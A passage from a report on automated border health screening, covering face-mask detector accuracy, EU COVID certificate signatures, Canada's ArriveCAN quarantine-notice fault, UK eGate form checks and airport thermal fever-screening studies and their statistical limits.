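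Sommana, Watchareeruetai and Ganguly (2021), in *Development of a face mask detection pipeline for mask-wearing monitoring*, used separate modules to find faces and to check them for masks, so that they could try different face detectors with the same kind of small classifier. Other systems, including one from the Chinese company AIZOO Tech, use a single network for both tasks. *Deep Learning Framework to Detect Face Masks from Video Footage* (2020) points out that when the steps are separate, the classifier cannot correct the face detector's mistakes. If the detector misses an unmasked face, the system gives no alert, and if it mistakes an object such as a handbag for a face, the classifier labels it anyway.

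Masks worn below the nose are hard to classify as well as detect. *Real-time Face Mask Detection in Video Data* (2021) describes a method from Adnane Cabani and colleagues that looks for a nose and a mouth on each face. It treats a visible mouth as no mask, a visible nose without a mouth as a wrongly worn mask, and neither as a correctly worn one. A hand over the nose and mouth would therefore count as a mask. A program with only two categories, masked and unmasked, has to assign a mask worn below the nose to one of them. Researchers also disagree about what "wrongly worn" means. One group, for example, included masks that left part of the chin uncovered.

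### How often mask detectors are wrong

*Detection of a facemask in real-time using deep learning methods* (2024) lists accuracies from 74.6% to 99.9% for earlier classifiers. The highest is a training accuracy, which researchers measured on the pictures they had used to train the classifier. Several of the listed projects had not tested incorrectly worn masks.

Wrongly worn masks are also rare in the photo collections researchers use for testing. One of the larger collections, the Face-Mask Label Dataset, has 29,532 correctly masked faces, 32,012 unmasked ones and only 1,528 wrongly masked ones, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Masked Faces* (2024). A program that accepted every wrongly worn mask as correct but made no other mistakes would still be 97.6% accurate on that collection.

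The team that compiled it reported a mean average precision of over 95% for its detector. This measure combines how many faces a program finds with how many it labels correctly across a range of thresholds, so the score does not mean that the detector errs on 5% of travellers. The detector also beat three existing products by a wide margin, but *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022) notes that the comparison was uneven. The three products had been trained only to detect whether a mask was present, while the test required them to detect whether it was worn correctly.

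Some of the test collections contain labeling mistakes. Sommana and colleagues had to correct labels in AIZOO's test set before using it, and another collection labels some people with wrongly worn masks simply as masked. A difference of a percentage point or two between detectors may therefore mean very little.

Face angle probably matters more. The 2024 comparison lists a method called HGL as 93.64% accurate on faces seen from the front and 87.17% on faces seen from the side, so the error rate roughly doubles. But HGL was designed to determine which way a masked head was turned, so these figures are only indirect evidence about mask detection. In *Robust Face Mask Detection with Combined Frontal and Angled Viewed Faces*, Tarun, Lopez and colleagues (2022) tried to fix an earlier detector trained only on people looking straight into the camera. The 2020 video framework, however, recognised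 masks in most side views and on people far from the camera.

There is much less evidence on types of mask. The earlier detector that Tarun and colleagues worked from also judged whether a mask was a medically approved type. *Real-time Face Mask Detection in Video Data* criticises another project for using only 4,095 pictures, which might not represent the face coverings or ethnic groups that a system would encounter in use. An airport would have to test a detector to find out how it handles scarves or patterned cloth.

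Tests of the effect of skin colour have mostly concerned the first step, finding the face. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) measured the errors commercial services made on artificially degraded pictures. The average error was 8.5% for people with lighter skin and 9.7% for people with darker skin, and dim light made it worse for both. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and Nijssen (2026) labelled 16,256 pictures by perceived ethnicity and sex and trained a widely used detection program on them. The program was notably worse at finding Black faces.

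Neither study tested mask detection, but both are relevant to it. If a camera monitoring a hall missed Black faces more often, unmasked Black travellers would be less likely to trigger an alert. At a gate that opens only after detecting a masked face, the same weakness would delay Black travellers who were wearing masks as required.

Live video adds another difficulty because each person appears in many frames. Suppose a detector mislabels a masked face as unmasked in 5% of frames, and a traveller is in view for 50 frames. If the errors were independent and one bad frame were enough to trigger an alert, 92% of masked travellers would be wrongly flagged. Requiring most of the 50 frames to agree would remove nearly all of these false alerts. But real errors are not independent, because a mask that looks like a chin in one frame will probably look like a chin in the next.

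If few travellers were unmasked, most mask alerts would be false, as with fever. For example, if 2% of travellers were unmasked and the system had 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, only 28% of its alerts would be correct. That rate would be tolerable for masks but not for fever, because an officer can dismiss a false mask alert at a glance.

### Mask detection on French public transport

The evaluations above used collected photographs or video of public places and were not trials at border checkpoints. The best-documented official use, on public transport in France, produced no alerts about individuals.

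In May 2020, the Paris metro authority planned a trial of Datakalab software to measure how many passengers were wearing masks. Datakalab's chief executive told BNN Bloomberg (2020) that the company stored no data and sent results to the authorities only after 15 minutes. In June, according to Eunews, the French data protection authority, CNIL, objected that the trial did not comply with the law. The government then drafted a decree to permit such systems.

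CNIL's *Délibération n° 2020-136 du 17 décembre 2020 portant avis* (2020) describes software that would be added to existing security cameras to calculate the share of passengers wearing masks. If the share was too low, the operator could broadcast a general announcement or move information staff to the station later. The operator could not use the software to identify or punish anyone, or to send enforcement officers to the spot. CNIL accepted this purpose but warned that such cameras could accustom people to surveillance. The decree applied for one year from 11 March 2021, according to the Automobile Club.

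Counting unmasked passengers is much easier than picking them out individually. If a detector misses 5% of bare faces and wrongly flags 5% of masked ones, the operator can correct the total for both errors without knowing which faces the detector got wrong, but an officer who has to approach a particular passenger needs to know whether the detector was wrong about that person.

Mask detection plays little part in the 2026 outbreak measures described earlier. Ebola spreads mainly through contact with body fluids, so screening staff would learn very little from a missing mask.

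### What a signed certificate proves

To check a health document, the software reads it, tests whether it is authentic, matches it to the traveller's passport and applies the entry rule. The EU Digital COVID Certificate, which EU countries issued from 2021, shows what each of these four steps can establish.

The certificate was a QR code on paper or on a phone. It contained the holder's name and date of birth, the details of a vaccination, negative test or recovery, and a digital signature. To make the signature, the issuer's computer reduced the record to a short string called a hash and combined it with a private key that only the issuer held. The officer's app calculated the record's hash again and used the matching public key to check it against the signature. If someone had changed even one digit of a date, the hash would be different and the check would fail. EU countries shared their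 public keys through a common gateway, so an officer in Lisbon could check an Estonian certificate without contacting Estonia.

A valid signature on a health certificate proves that the record came from someone with access to the issuer's key and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the record is accurate. A clinic could enter a dose it never gave, and the certificate would still pass every technical test.

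The signature also does not show that the person presenting the certificate is the person it names. The certificate had no photograph, so someone had to compare the name and date of birth with those in a passport. It included the name in the simplified spelling used in a passport's machine-readable lines, which avoided many mismatches caused by accents and different alphabets.

The EU Digital COVID Certificate recorded facts about the traveller, but not whether they could enter a country. From February 2022, EU travel rules accepted proof of a primary course of vaccination for 270 days after the last dose. The checking software had to count the days and apply each country's current rules. An error in either step could give the wrong result for a genuine and accurate certificate.

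| What is wrong | Example | Does the signature test fail? | What might reveal the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged document | A traveller changes the date of a dose | Yes | Scanning the code instead of glancing at it |
| Genuine document, false content | A clinic records a dose it never gave | No | The clinic's stock and appointment records |
| Genuine document, wrong person | A traveller shows a friend's code | No | Comparison with the passport |
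| Faulty rule in the software | The program counts 270 days from the wrong dose | No | Tests with known answers, or complaints |

Forgers and dishonest clinics usually help people past a check that should have stopped them. A faulty rule in the software can also stop people who have met every requirement, and it affects everyone in the same circumstances until somebody corrects it.

### ArriveCAN's mistaken quarantine notices

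Canada had a fault of this last kind in the summer of 2022. Travellers had to report their vaccination status through an app or website called ArriveCAN, and those who qualified as fully vaccinated were exempt from a 14-day quarantine. The software determined whether each traveller was exempt and stored the result in a field named "quarantine_exempted".

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Erroneous quarantine notifications from ArriveCAN* (2023) describes a fault in version 3.0 of the app, which the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA) released on 28 June 2022. If people using an Apple device selected the travellers for a trip, saved the form and finished it later, the app never calculated the field that determined whether a traveller had to quarantine. The field kept its default value, "false", which meant that quarantine was required.

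Border officers could not see the mistake because they reviewed submissions in a separate program, the Contact Trace Desktop App, which did not use the faulty field and made its own assessment. It correctly showed the affected travellers as vaccinated and exempt, so the officers did not tell them to quarantine. Officers reviewed every submission at land crossings, but at airports they reviewed only those for which ArriveCAN had determined that quarantine was required or could not determine whether it was required.

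That correct decision had no effect on ArriveCAN, because an officer's review updated the field only if the officer changed something on the screen, and here there was nothing to change. The officers never saw the automated recommendation, so this was not automation bias, which is the tendency to follow such a recommendation against other evidence.

After the travellers entered Canada, ArriveCAN sent them notifications and emails telling them to quarantine and report on their health or risk fines of up to $5,000. The faulty value also went to the Public Health Agency of Canada. Its staff could telephone people who did not respond, and would have believed that the travellers were required to quarantine.

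About 10,200 people received the notices, or 0.5% of the submissions in the period, which implies about two million submissions. CBSA said it identified the fault on 14 July and fixed it by 20 July, although a government answer on openparliament.ca (2022) gives 21 July as the date of the fix. The Public Health Agency emailed the affected travellers on 26 July and again on 4 August. Someone who arrived on the first day and obeyed the notice would have finished a 14-day quarantine on 12 July, two days before CBSA found the fault. The Commissioner's findings do not include the number of people who obeyed.

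CBSA learned of the fault from travellers. The notices directed them to a contact page with a 24-hour telephone line and a form. Agents on the support lines told vaccinated callers to ignore the notices, update the app and explain the situation when a public health officer rang. But the government's answer in Parliament advised travellers to answer the calls factually, or to follow the recommendations of the official they spoke to, who might have had the wrong information. None of this advice corrected the record, and according to the complainant, affected travellers could not file new submissions.

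Since at least 27 April, two months before version 3.0, the contact form had included an option for vaccinated people who received quarantine notices by mistake. The Commissioner took this as evidence that CBSA had already considered the risk.

CBSA replied that it had run more than 1,800 test cases on the new version and more than 2,700 regression tests, which check whether an update has broken something that used to work. It argued that nobody can find every error before a release. The Commissioner agreed, but CBSA had not shown that saving a form and returning to it was unusual. After the fault, CBSA added 100 regression tests for the save feature.

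The Commissioner found that CBSA had broken the Privacy Act by not taking all reasonable steps to keep such information accurate. CBSA had not tested thoroughly for the errors that would harm people most, had not ensured that an officer's decision controlled the outcome, and had been too slow to act on complaints. The Commissioner accepted that routine monitoring would probably have missed an error in 0.5% of submissions, but the many complaints from vaccinated people about quarantine notices should have led to a correction within days.

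The finding about officers is probably the most relevant to other automated checks. In October 2021, an official assessment had rated ArriveCAN's impact at only level 2 out of 4, partly because an officer would inspect doubtful vaccination records by hand. The 2022 fault bypassed that safeguard. The Commissioner proposed requiring the officer to record a decision and the information behind it, and allowing only that recorded decision to trigger a quarantine order. Under that design, a default value of "false" could have sent a traveller to an officer but could not have triggered a notice.

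CBSA disputed the finding and at first refused to correct the stored records, saying it no longer used them and would delete them after two years. It had corrected them by 30 May 2023, the day the Commissioner's special report reached Parliament.

A later audit, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Report 1—ArriveCAN* (2024), found that poor records of testing were common throughout the project. It counted 177 releases in two and a half years, 25 of them major. The auditors found no evidence of user testing for 12 of the major releases, incomplete results for 10, and complete results for 3. The audit gives the version 3.0 fault as an example of the risk. The poor records make CBSA's claim of 1,800 test cases harder to verify but don't contradict it, since an agency can run tests without properly recording the results.

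The Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada found that the project team had discussed development and testing on the messaging platform Slack, and that the workspace was permanently deleted in May 2023 without a documented review of its contents. A separate investigation by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) examined contractors' access to ArriveCAN data and found no breach of the Privacy Act, but it did not overturn the finding about the quarantine notices.

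### Checking a form at a passport gate

From June 2020, most people arriving in the UK had to submit a passenger locator form with their contact details and recent travel history. The Home Office later added questions about vaccination and quarantine bookings. Before the forms were checked automatically, Border Force officers checked them by hand, so many travellers could not use the automatic passport gates (eGates).

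Business Travel News Europe reported that the government planned to have the gates check whether travellers had completed the form, to provide "strong assurance" that arrivals were following the rules. When a traveller scanned a passport, the gate's software would look for a matching form and refer them to an officer if it could not clear them. The Home Office's *Border Force health measures factsheet* (2021) said in June that upgraded gates were working at Gatwick and two Heathrow terminals. The National Audit Office's *Managing cross-border travel during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) dates the automatic form check to October 2021, so the Home Office may have introduced it in stages.

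The check established that a form existed. The auditors found that it had limited ability to detect inaccurate answers, because travellers declared the information themselves. Automatic verification of some fields could catch certain mistakes, but a form that left out a country would usually look complete. From February 2021, airlines and other carriers had to check every passenger's form, and they also concentrated on whether it existed.

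Officers could look more closely, but there were too few of them. The Home Office factsheet put a manual check at about 2 minutes for a traveller who had followed the rules, down from 5 or 6, and at 30 to 45 minutes for one who had not. In October 2021, about 5.1 million forms needed checking. Spending 2 minutes on each would have taken about 171,000 hours, roughly a month's work for more than 1,000 officers. Border Force had cut its checks to a random sample in July, and in October it checked 0.4% of the forms.

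The Home Office estimated compliance at up to 99%, based on the high rates that carriers found and supported by the Border Force sample and the automatic checks. That figure is more convincing as an estimate of how many people submitted a form than of how many filled it in truthfully. From February 2021 to January 2022, officers checked about 3.5 million forms and identified 2,553 offences, or about 7 in 10,000. But they sometimes let people correct and resubmit a form, so the number of offences understates the number of errors. Regulators also collected £3 million in fines from carriers for more than 7,000 cases of inadequate checking.

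### After the COVID-19 checks

The UK withdrew its locator form on 18 March 2022. Its ePassport gates still check digital records, but these now concern permission to travel. *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)*, official guidance updated on 3 November 2026, lists a missing electronic travel authorisation or eVisa among the possible reasons for sending someone to an officer. ArriveCAN stopped collecting health information in October 2022 and remains in use for customs and immigration declarations, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada. The EU certificate scheme ended in June 2023, and WHO adopted its technology for a wider network of health certificates.

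Travellers still answer health questions in online declarations and digital arrival cards. Singapore's arrival card and the online form at Entebbe, for example, both include a health declaration. Software can reject incomplete declarations, match completed ones to passports and send anyone who reports a fever or a visit to an affected area to an officer. A digital signature could show that the traveller's answers had not changed since submission, but not that they were true.

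## Airport studies that compared scanners with a second measurement

A camera's temperature reading is easy to check with a thermometer, unlike most answers on a health declaration. Researchers made this check in Cairns in 2006, Christchurch in 2008, Narita in 2009–10 and at a Korean airport in 2012. The teams differed in which travellers they chose to measure, and this largely determines what their figures mean.

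### Why travellers without an alert matter

An airport that rechecks only flagged travellers learns what share of its alerts are correct. It can't calculate the camera's sensitivity, because it doesn't know how many travellers with a fever left without being flagged. The camera in the first worked example gave 509 alerts, 9 of them correct. The records of the secondary checks would be the same whether 10 travellers had a fever and the camera detected 90% of them, or 90 had a fever and it detected 10%.

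The Government of Canada's *Thermal image scanners to detect fever in airline passengers, Vancouver and Toronto* reports that during the SARS outbreak, staff at the two airports sent everyone with a high scanner reading to a nurse.

A study will misjudge a scanner's accuracy if the only unflagged travellers it measures are those who come forward themselves. If 100 of 10,000 travellers have a fever, a camera with 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity will flag 60 of them, along with 495 people without a fever. Suppose 10 unflagged travellers with a fever and 50 without one then go to the health desk because they feel ill. A study of everyone at the desk would find that the camera had flagged 60 of the 70 people with a fever and passed 50 of the 545 without one. It would therefore estimate sensitivity at 86% instead of 60%, and specificity at 9% instead of 95%. Epidemiologists call this verification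 bias. To avoid it, researchers have to measure everyone, or measure a random sample of the unflagged travellers and scale up the result.

### Christchurch: measuring travellers regardless of the camera

Priest, Duncan and colleagues (2011), in *Thermal Image Scanning for Influenza Border Screening*, measured travellers whether or not a camera would have flagged them. They worked at Christchurch airport in New Zealand for 23 days in August and September 2008, during the influenza season. Travellers on flights from Australia received a questionnaire about symptoms, and 5,274 returned it. The team had marked half of the forms and distributed them at random. It invited everyone who had a marked form or reported a symptom, such as a cough or a runny nose, to be measured.

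Each volunteer sat about a metre from a thermal camera, which recorded the warmest point on the front of the face. A nurse then swabbed the nose and throat for influenza and took an ear temperature.

Of the 1,275 participants, 1,063 held marked forms. Most of the other 212 were included because they had reported symptoms. Including them helped Priest and colleagues find more cases of influenza, but it meant the sample was slightly sicker than the passengers as a whole. The team therefore used all the participants to calculate sensitivity and specificity, but only those with marked forms to estimate prevalence.

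| What the camera had to detect | Threshold (face) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Prevalence | Share of alerts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear temperature of 37.8 °C or more | 35.9 °C | 86% | 71% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Ear temperature of 37.5 °C or more | 35.4 °C | 84% | 39% | 3.0% | 4.1% |
| Influenza infection | 35.4 °C | 87% | 39% | 2% | 2.8% |

On a flight with 300 people, the first row would mean about 87 alerts to find one fever.

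The team chose each threshold to bring sensitivity as close as possible to 85%, so the low specificity is more informative than the sensitivity. It is also more reliable, because only seven participants had an ear temperature of 37.8 °C or more. The camera detected six of them, which is compatible with a true sensitivity from about 42% to almost 100%. Two of the seven had reported no symptoms, so the questionnaire would have missed them.

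Priest and colleagues regard their results as the best that could be expected from border screening. The participants sat still, took off their glasses and faced the camera one at a time, in a hall that stayed at 20.5 °C. The nurses took only a single ear reading, however, and random errors in that reading may have made the camera look somewhat worse than it was.

### Influenza without a fever

The swabs identified 30 travellers with influenza. None of them had an ear temperature of 37.8 °C or more, and only two reached 37.5 °C, although 27 had symptoms. An airport that flagged travellers by camera and then swabbed only those with an ear temperature of at least 37.8 °C would have missed all 30.

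Even the ear thermometer was hardly better than guessing at detecting influenza, with an AUC of 0.52. The camera had an AUC of 0.66, but the estimates are uncertain enough that the difference could be due to chance. Detecting 26 of the 30 infected travellers would have required an ear threshold of 36.2 °C, a normal temperature that 89% of the uninfected travellers exceeded.

The type of influenza partly explains why none of the 30 infected travellers had a fever. Twenty-seven of them had influenza B, which causes fever less often than influenza A. In volunteer experiments that Priest and colleagues cite, 7 of 101 people infected with influenza B had a fever, compared with 88 of 285 infected with an H1N1 strain of influenza A. At those rates, about three of the Christchurch group would have had a fever, and the chance of finding none would be about one in 20. People with high fevers may also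 have stayed at home or taken medicine before flying. If all 30 had caught influenza A, the same rates would predict about nine fevers, so the Christchurch result can't be applied to an influenza A pandemic.

Some of the 30 may no longer have been infectious, because the laboratory test detects viral genetic material, not live virus. Eight had been ill for more than five days. But 11 had developed symptoms within the previous two days, and Priest and colleagues think that at least a third of the 30 were infectious on or after arrival.

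In *Fever screening during the influenza (H1N1-2009) pandemic at Narita International Airport, Japan*, Nishiura and Kamiya (2011) analysed 16 influenza cases that the airport confirmed between 28 April and 18 June 2009 among passengers from Canada, Mexico and the United States. Fifteen had influenza A, including nine with the new pandemic strain. Two of those nine (22%) had an armpit temperature of at least 38 °C on arrival, as did three of the seven passengers without that strain.

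The true share with a fever was probably even lower. Staff tested passengers who had a fever or at least two respiratory symptoms, so the sample would have missed most infected people with neither. However, nine people are too few for a precise estimate, and Nishiura and Kamiya give a range of 0 to 56%.

Ten of the 16 had taken cold medicine containing a fever reducer. Nishiura and Kamiya compare the 22% who had a fever at Narita with 94% of confirmed American cases, and suggest that such drugs may have cut the risk of fever by 76%. The comparison is weak, because American doctors were presumably more likely to test patients who had a fever. Even among the three pandemic cases at Narita who had taken no medicine, only one had a fever.

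The sensitivity of the whole procedure is the share of infected travellers who have a fever multiplied by the share of fevers the camera detects. Using 22% from Narita for the first share and 86% from Christchurch for the second, cameras would flag about 19% of infected travellers because of a fever. Even a camera that detected every fever would flag only 22%.

### The same camera in Cairns

In *Investigation of the optimal assessment of febrile passengers*, McBride and Buikstra (2007) ran a camera at Cairns airport in Australia from April to September 2006. The region is prone to dengue outbreaks, and they wanted to know whether fever screening could catch imported cases and how best to arrange medical assessments for passengers with a fever.

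The camera screened 181,759 passengers. Of those it flagged, 963 agreed to an ear reading according to the report's summary, or 956 according to its results chapter. Of these, 118 had a fever, which is 12% on either count. McBride and Buikstra defined fever as 37.8 °C or more, or 37.5 °C or more for passengers who felt unwell.

This is eight times the share of correct alerts in Christchurch, although both teams used the same models of FLIR camera and ear thermometer. In Cairns, the threshold averaged 35.3 °C and the camera flagged 0.6% of passengers. In Christchurch, a threshold of 35.4 °C would have flagged 62%. For most of the Cairns trial, staff set the threshold 1.3 °C above the average reading of recent passengers, so a typical passenger's reading must have been about 34 °C. More than half of the Christchurch participants had readings at least 1.4 °C higher.

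Passengers at Cairns walked past the camera about two metres away, and it mainly measured their foreheads. This probably explains much of the difference. Copying a threshold from one camera to another is therefore risky, even if the cameras are identical. Wnuk-Scardaccione and Bilski note that many large screening programmes, including those at airports, had no validated threshold.

In the final month of the Cairns study, staff checked for missed fevers by taking the ear temperatures of 292 randomly chosen passengers who had not triggered an alert. They found none. McBride and Buikstra treated the camera's sensitivity as a reason to use it, but fevers are so rare that this sample was far too small to establish sensitivity. Finding none in 292 is compatible with a fever rate of up to 1% among unflagged passengers, or about 1,800 missed fevers over the six months. If the camera had missed as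 many fevers as it caught, a sample of this size would have contained none 83% of the time.

The prevalence in Christchurch allows a rough estimate of the Cairns camera's sensitivity. If 0.5% of the Cairns passengers had a temperature of 37.8 °C or more, about 850 did, and the camera found 92 of them (the other 26 of the 118 had milder fevers). Its sensitivity would then have been about 11%. This estimate is unreliable because the two groups of passengers came from different places and the Christchurch prevalence is based on only five people.

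Specificity is easier to estimate from flagged travellers, because almost everyone else has a normal temperature. Screening at Cairns produced fewer than 950 false alerts among more than 180,000 passengers, so its specificity was above 99%.

For five weeks, the team used a fixed threshold of 35.4 °C instead of one that moved with the passengers' average. The share of correct alerts dropped from 14% to 5%, and McBride and Buikstra suspected that the camera was missing fevers. The lower share alone doesn't establish that, because it would also drop if fewer passengers had a fever. But the number of fevers found also fell, from about four every five days to one every four days, even though the period included the busiest month of the trial. Unlike a fixed threshold, a moving one can compensate for a cold hall or a drifting camera.

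The trial found no dengue, but it took place in the southern winter, when few passengers were likely to be carrying the virus, and most passengers with a fever never had a medical assessment. Of the 118 passengers, 76 agreed to join the study and 19 were assessed. Only 7 of 18 accepted immediate testing at the airport, which the team had expected to be popular. Of those referred to a family doctor, 6 of 31 went when the visit was free and 6 of 27 when they had to pay. The diagnoses included two cases of malaria and one of influenza A. McBride, Buikstra and Fitzgerald (2010), in *Investigation of febrile passengers detected by infrared thermal scanning*, concluded that airports should not rely on voluntary participation to detect imported contagious diseases.

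### A sample of suspects at Narita

Nishiura and Kamiya's second dataset runs from September 2009 to January 2010, when 9.1 million arriving passengers walked past eight cameras at Narita. It covers 1,049 people: passengers with a camera reading of at least 35.4 °C, passengers who reported symptoms, and their relatives or friends. The cameras flagged 930 of these people, and quarantine staff took the armpit temperature of all 1,049.

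For a fever of 38 °C or more, Nishiura and Kamiya report 51% sensitivity and 82% specificity, with 62% of alerts correct. Nearly everyone in their sample had already triggered an alert at Narita, and the researchers looked for the face temperature reading that best separated those with a fever from those without. The figures therefore don't show how accurate the alerts that Narita's officers received were.

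Leaving out millions of passengers with cool faces, who are easy to classify, lowered the specificity. But a high share of alerts were correct because 37% of the sample had a fever. Nishiura and Kamiya warn that their estimates of sensitivity and specificity apply only to the people they examined, and that a smaller share of alerts would be correct among all passengers.

They also analysed the 285 people who had reported symptoms, a fairer test because the cameras had not selected them. For a fever of 37.5 °C or more, sensitivity was 76%, specificity was 72% and the AUC was 0.80. That AUC is better than Christchurch's 0.71 for the same definition, even though Narita's cameras stood 3 to 19 metres from the passengers. The fevers at Narita were probably easier to detect. Nearly half of the self-reporting passengers with a fever had a temperature of at least 38.5 °C, whereas in Christchurch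 only 7 of the 38 people with a fever reached 37.8 °C.

### Six fevers in a year in Korea

*Fever Screening and Detection of Febrile Arrivals at an International Airport* (Cho and Yoon, 2014) used a Korean airport's records for 2012. That year, 355,887 people arrived from countries on Korea's quarantine list and handed in health declarations. Of these, 608 reported at least one symptom and had their ear temperature taken, and six had a temperature of 37.8 °C or higher. Cho and Yoon report a fever prevalence of 0.002%.

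That figure counts only the fevers that screening found, so the true prevalence was almost certainly higher. The Christchurch prevalence, which includes people no camera would have flagged, was nearly 300 times as high. At Christchurch's rate, about 1,700 of the Korean arrivals would have had a fever. Christchurch's figure comes from the influenza season, which may explain some of the gap but hardly all of it. Cho and Yoon compare their result with a prevalence of 0.004% in Japan in 2009. Dividing the fevers found in Narita's second dataset by all its passengers gives the same percentage.

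The records are more useful for judging the declarations. Staff measured a fever in two of the 31 people who reported one and in four of the 577 who reported only other symptoms. If officers had measured only the people who reported a fever, they would have missed four of the six cases, which supports the Korean practice of measuring anyone who reports any symptom.

The records are of little use for judging the camera. Cho and Yoon write that it flagged nobody without symptoms at its threshold of 36 °C, but also that their data exclude such people. If the camera did flag none of about 355,000 symptom-free arrivals, the threshold was probably too high for the readings it produced. In Christchurch, a threshold of 35.9 °C flagged 29% of participants.

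Cho and Yoon also found no statistically significant difference between the camera and the ear thermometer, and concluded that the methods complement each other. They compared the two in only the six people with a fever, whose readings averaged 36.8 °C on the camera and 38.1 °C in the ear. With so few people, the results are compatible with a camera that reads anywhere from 4.3 °C too low to 1.7 °C too high on average. Perpetuini and colleagues repeat the finding of no difference in their overview without giving the group's size, so a reader could easily take it as evidence that the camera was accurate.

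### What each design can establish

| Study | Who had a second measurement | Reference | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christchurch, 2008 (Priest and colleagues) | 1,275 volunteers, whatever their camera reading | Ear thermometer and influenza swab | Specificity and share of alerts correct; sensitivity only roughly |
| Cairns, 2006 (McBride and Buikstra) | About 960 flagged passengers and 292 unflagged ones | Ear thermometer | Share of alerts correct and specificity; almost nothing about sensitivity |
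| Narita, April–June 2009 (Nishiura and Kamiya) | 16 passengers with confirmed influenza | Armpit thermometer | Share of detected cases who had a fever |
| Narita, September 2009–January 2010 (Nishiura and Kamiya) | 1,049 passengers, mostly flagged | Armpit thermometer | Whether a higher reading meant a fever among suspects |
| Korea, 2012 (Cho and Yoon) | 608 arrivals with symptoms | Ear thermometer | Share of people reporting symptoms who had a fever |

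No airport study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested travellers who did not trigger an alert. Two recent papers from China use samples from flagged travellers only. *Epidemiological characteristics of imported influenza viruses at Shanghai entry–exit ports* covers 2017–2019 and 2023–2024, when officers rechecked arrivals whose foreheads measured 37.3 °C or more and laboratories tested those with a fever. *Genomic surveillance reveals multiple origins and local transmission of travel-associated chikungunya virus* uses blood from people who arrived at Kunming airport in 2019–2020 with a temperature of at least 37 °C. Both papers describe the viruses that travellers carried, which did not require measuring how many infected people the screening missed.

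Cost may be one reason nobody has repeated the Christchurch study on a larger scale. At the prevalence found there, a team would have to take the temperatures of more than 10,000 travellers to find 50 with a fever, which is still a modest number for estimating sensitivity.

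## What screening programmes have recorded since 2003

An airport that screens millions of people counts how many travellers pass through, how many its staff stop and how many of those turn out to have the disease. It can't take an ear reading from every traveller, as the Christchurch team did with its volunteers. If a doctor later diagnoses someone the checkpoint let through, and health authorities trace that person's journey, the programme can also count that case as a known miss.

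That count is seldom complete, so programme records are a poor guide to the share of infected travellers that screening catches, though they show fairly well what it costs and finds.

### Counts from nine programmes

Most of the table below comes from a 2021 review by Khaksari and colleagues, which gathered counts from airport programmes going back to SARS. The COVID-19 row comes from *Risk Assessment and Management of COVID-19 Among Travelers* (Dollard, Griffin and colleagues, 2020), CDC's own account of its programme. The last row comes from *Epidemiological characteristics of imported influenza viruses at Shanghai entry–exit ports*. A dash means the source gives no figure or does not specify the device.

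| Programme | Device | Travellers screened | Flagged or referred | Cases found | Cases known to be missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, SARS, 2003 | Camera | 1,172,986 | 2,889 | 0 | — |
| Taiwan, dengue, 2007–10 | Camera | 52,047,769 | 48,115 | 406 | 502 |
| Australia, influenza, 2009 | Camera | 625,147 | 5,845 | 3 | 42 |
| New Zealand, influenza, 2009 | — | 456,518 | 406 | 4 | 65 |
| Japan, influenza, 2009 | Camera | 471,733 | 805 | 10 | 141 |
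| US, UK and Australia, Ebola entry screening, 2014 | — | 5,503 | 222 | 0 | — |
| Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, Ebola exit screening, 2014–16 | — | 300,000 | — | 0 | 4 |
| US, COVID-19, 2020 | Hand-held | 766,044 | 298 | 9 | 14 |
| Shanghai, influenza, 2017–19 and 2023–24 | Camera | 95.6 million | 33,118 | 6,163 | — |

Two entries in the table above differ from the review by Khaksari and colleagues, which lists 45 undetected patients for Australia and 69 for New Zealand, with sensitivities of 6.67% and 5.80%. Those percentages are 3 divided by 45 and 4 divided by 69, so the review's totals must already include the cases that screening found. The table subtracts those cases to count only undetected patients.

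The numbers flagged are not comparable from row to row. Shanghai's figure of 33,118 counts people with a fever whom officers tested for influenza. The American figure of 298 counts people whom staff sent to a medical officer, mostly because of a cough. Canada's 2,889 may include people picked out by their answers to health questions. Ebola entry screening flagged 4% of travellers, while the US COVID-19 programme flagged 0.04%. This hundredfold gap probably reflects the rules for stopping someone more than how many people were ill.

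### Programmes that found no cases

Khaksari and colleagues give Canada's SARS screening a sensitivity of 0%, but they list no SARS patient who passed through the Canadian checkpoints. If there were none, the sensitivity is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero, and we can't tell from the record whether the scanners would have caught one. The same applies to the zeros their review lists for Ebola entry screening in 2014 and MERS screening in Indonesia in 2015.

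The review lists no influenza patients among the 9.1 million passengers at Narita in 2009–10, but that study compared the cameras with armpit thermometers, not with influenza tests, so this zero is not a count of infections.

Four travellers with Ebola are known to have left West Africa after exit screening began there, and screening detected none of them. That is a poor result, but four people are too few for a useful estimate of the detection rate. A system that detected half of all infected travellers would still miss four in a row about once in 16 times. Some of the four may also have had no symptoms when they left. The review gives separate figures for Sierra Leone, where staff flagged only 10 of 166,242 travellers.

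Repeatedly finding no cases shows that the disease was rare among the people screened and that nearly every alert was false. Canada stopped 2,889 people for SARS, and none of them had it.

### Influenza in 2009

The three influenza screening programmes of 2009 found similar shares of known cases, with 3 of 45 (6.7%) in Australia, 4 of 69 (5.8%) in New Zealand and 10 of 151 (6.6%) in Japan. The review also includes a count from several countries in the early months of COVID-19, when screening found 14 of 271 cases (5.2%).

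These shares are lower than the 19% calculated earlier by combining the fevers at Narita with the accuracy of the camera in Christchurch. This is as expected, since staff at Narita tested passengers who already had a fever or other symptoms, while the national counts include people who fell ill days after landing. The true shares are probably even lower, because the known cases would not include travellers with mild infections who never saw a doctor.

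Australia stopped 0.93% of travellers, about ten times New Zealand's share, but detected roughly the same proportion of its cases. It stopped nearly 2,000 people for each case found, compared with about 100 in New Zealand and 80 in Japan. Each country had too few cases to rule out a real difference in sensitivity.

Khaksari and colleagues also cite a comparison of 35 countries in that pandemic, which suggested that entry screening may have delayed local transmission by one to two weeks. Finding 6% of cases seems unlikely to explain such a delay. If the number of infected arrivals doubled every three days, removing 6% of them would delay an outbreak by about six hours. Countries that screened may also have taken other precautions, or screening may have kept some sick people from flying.

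### The US COVID-19 programme

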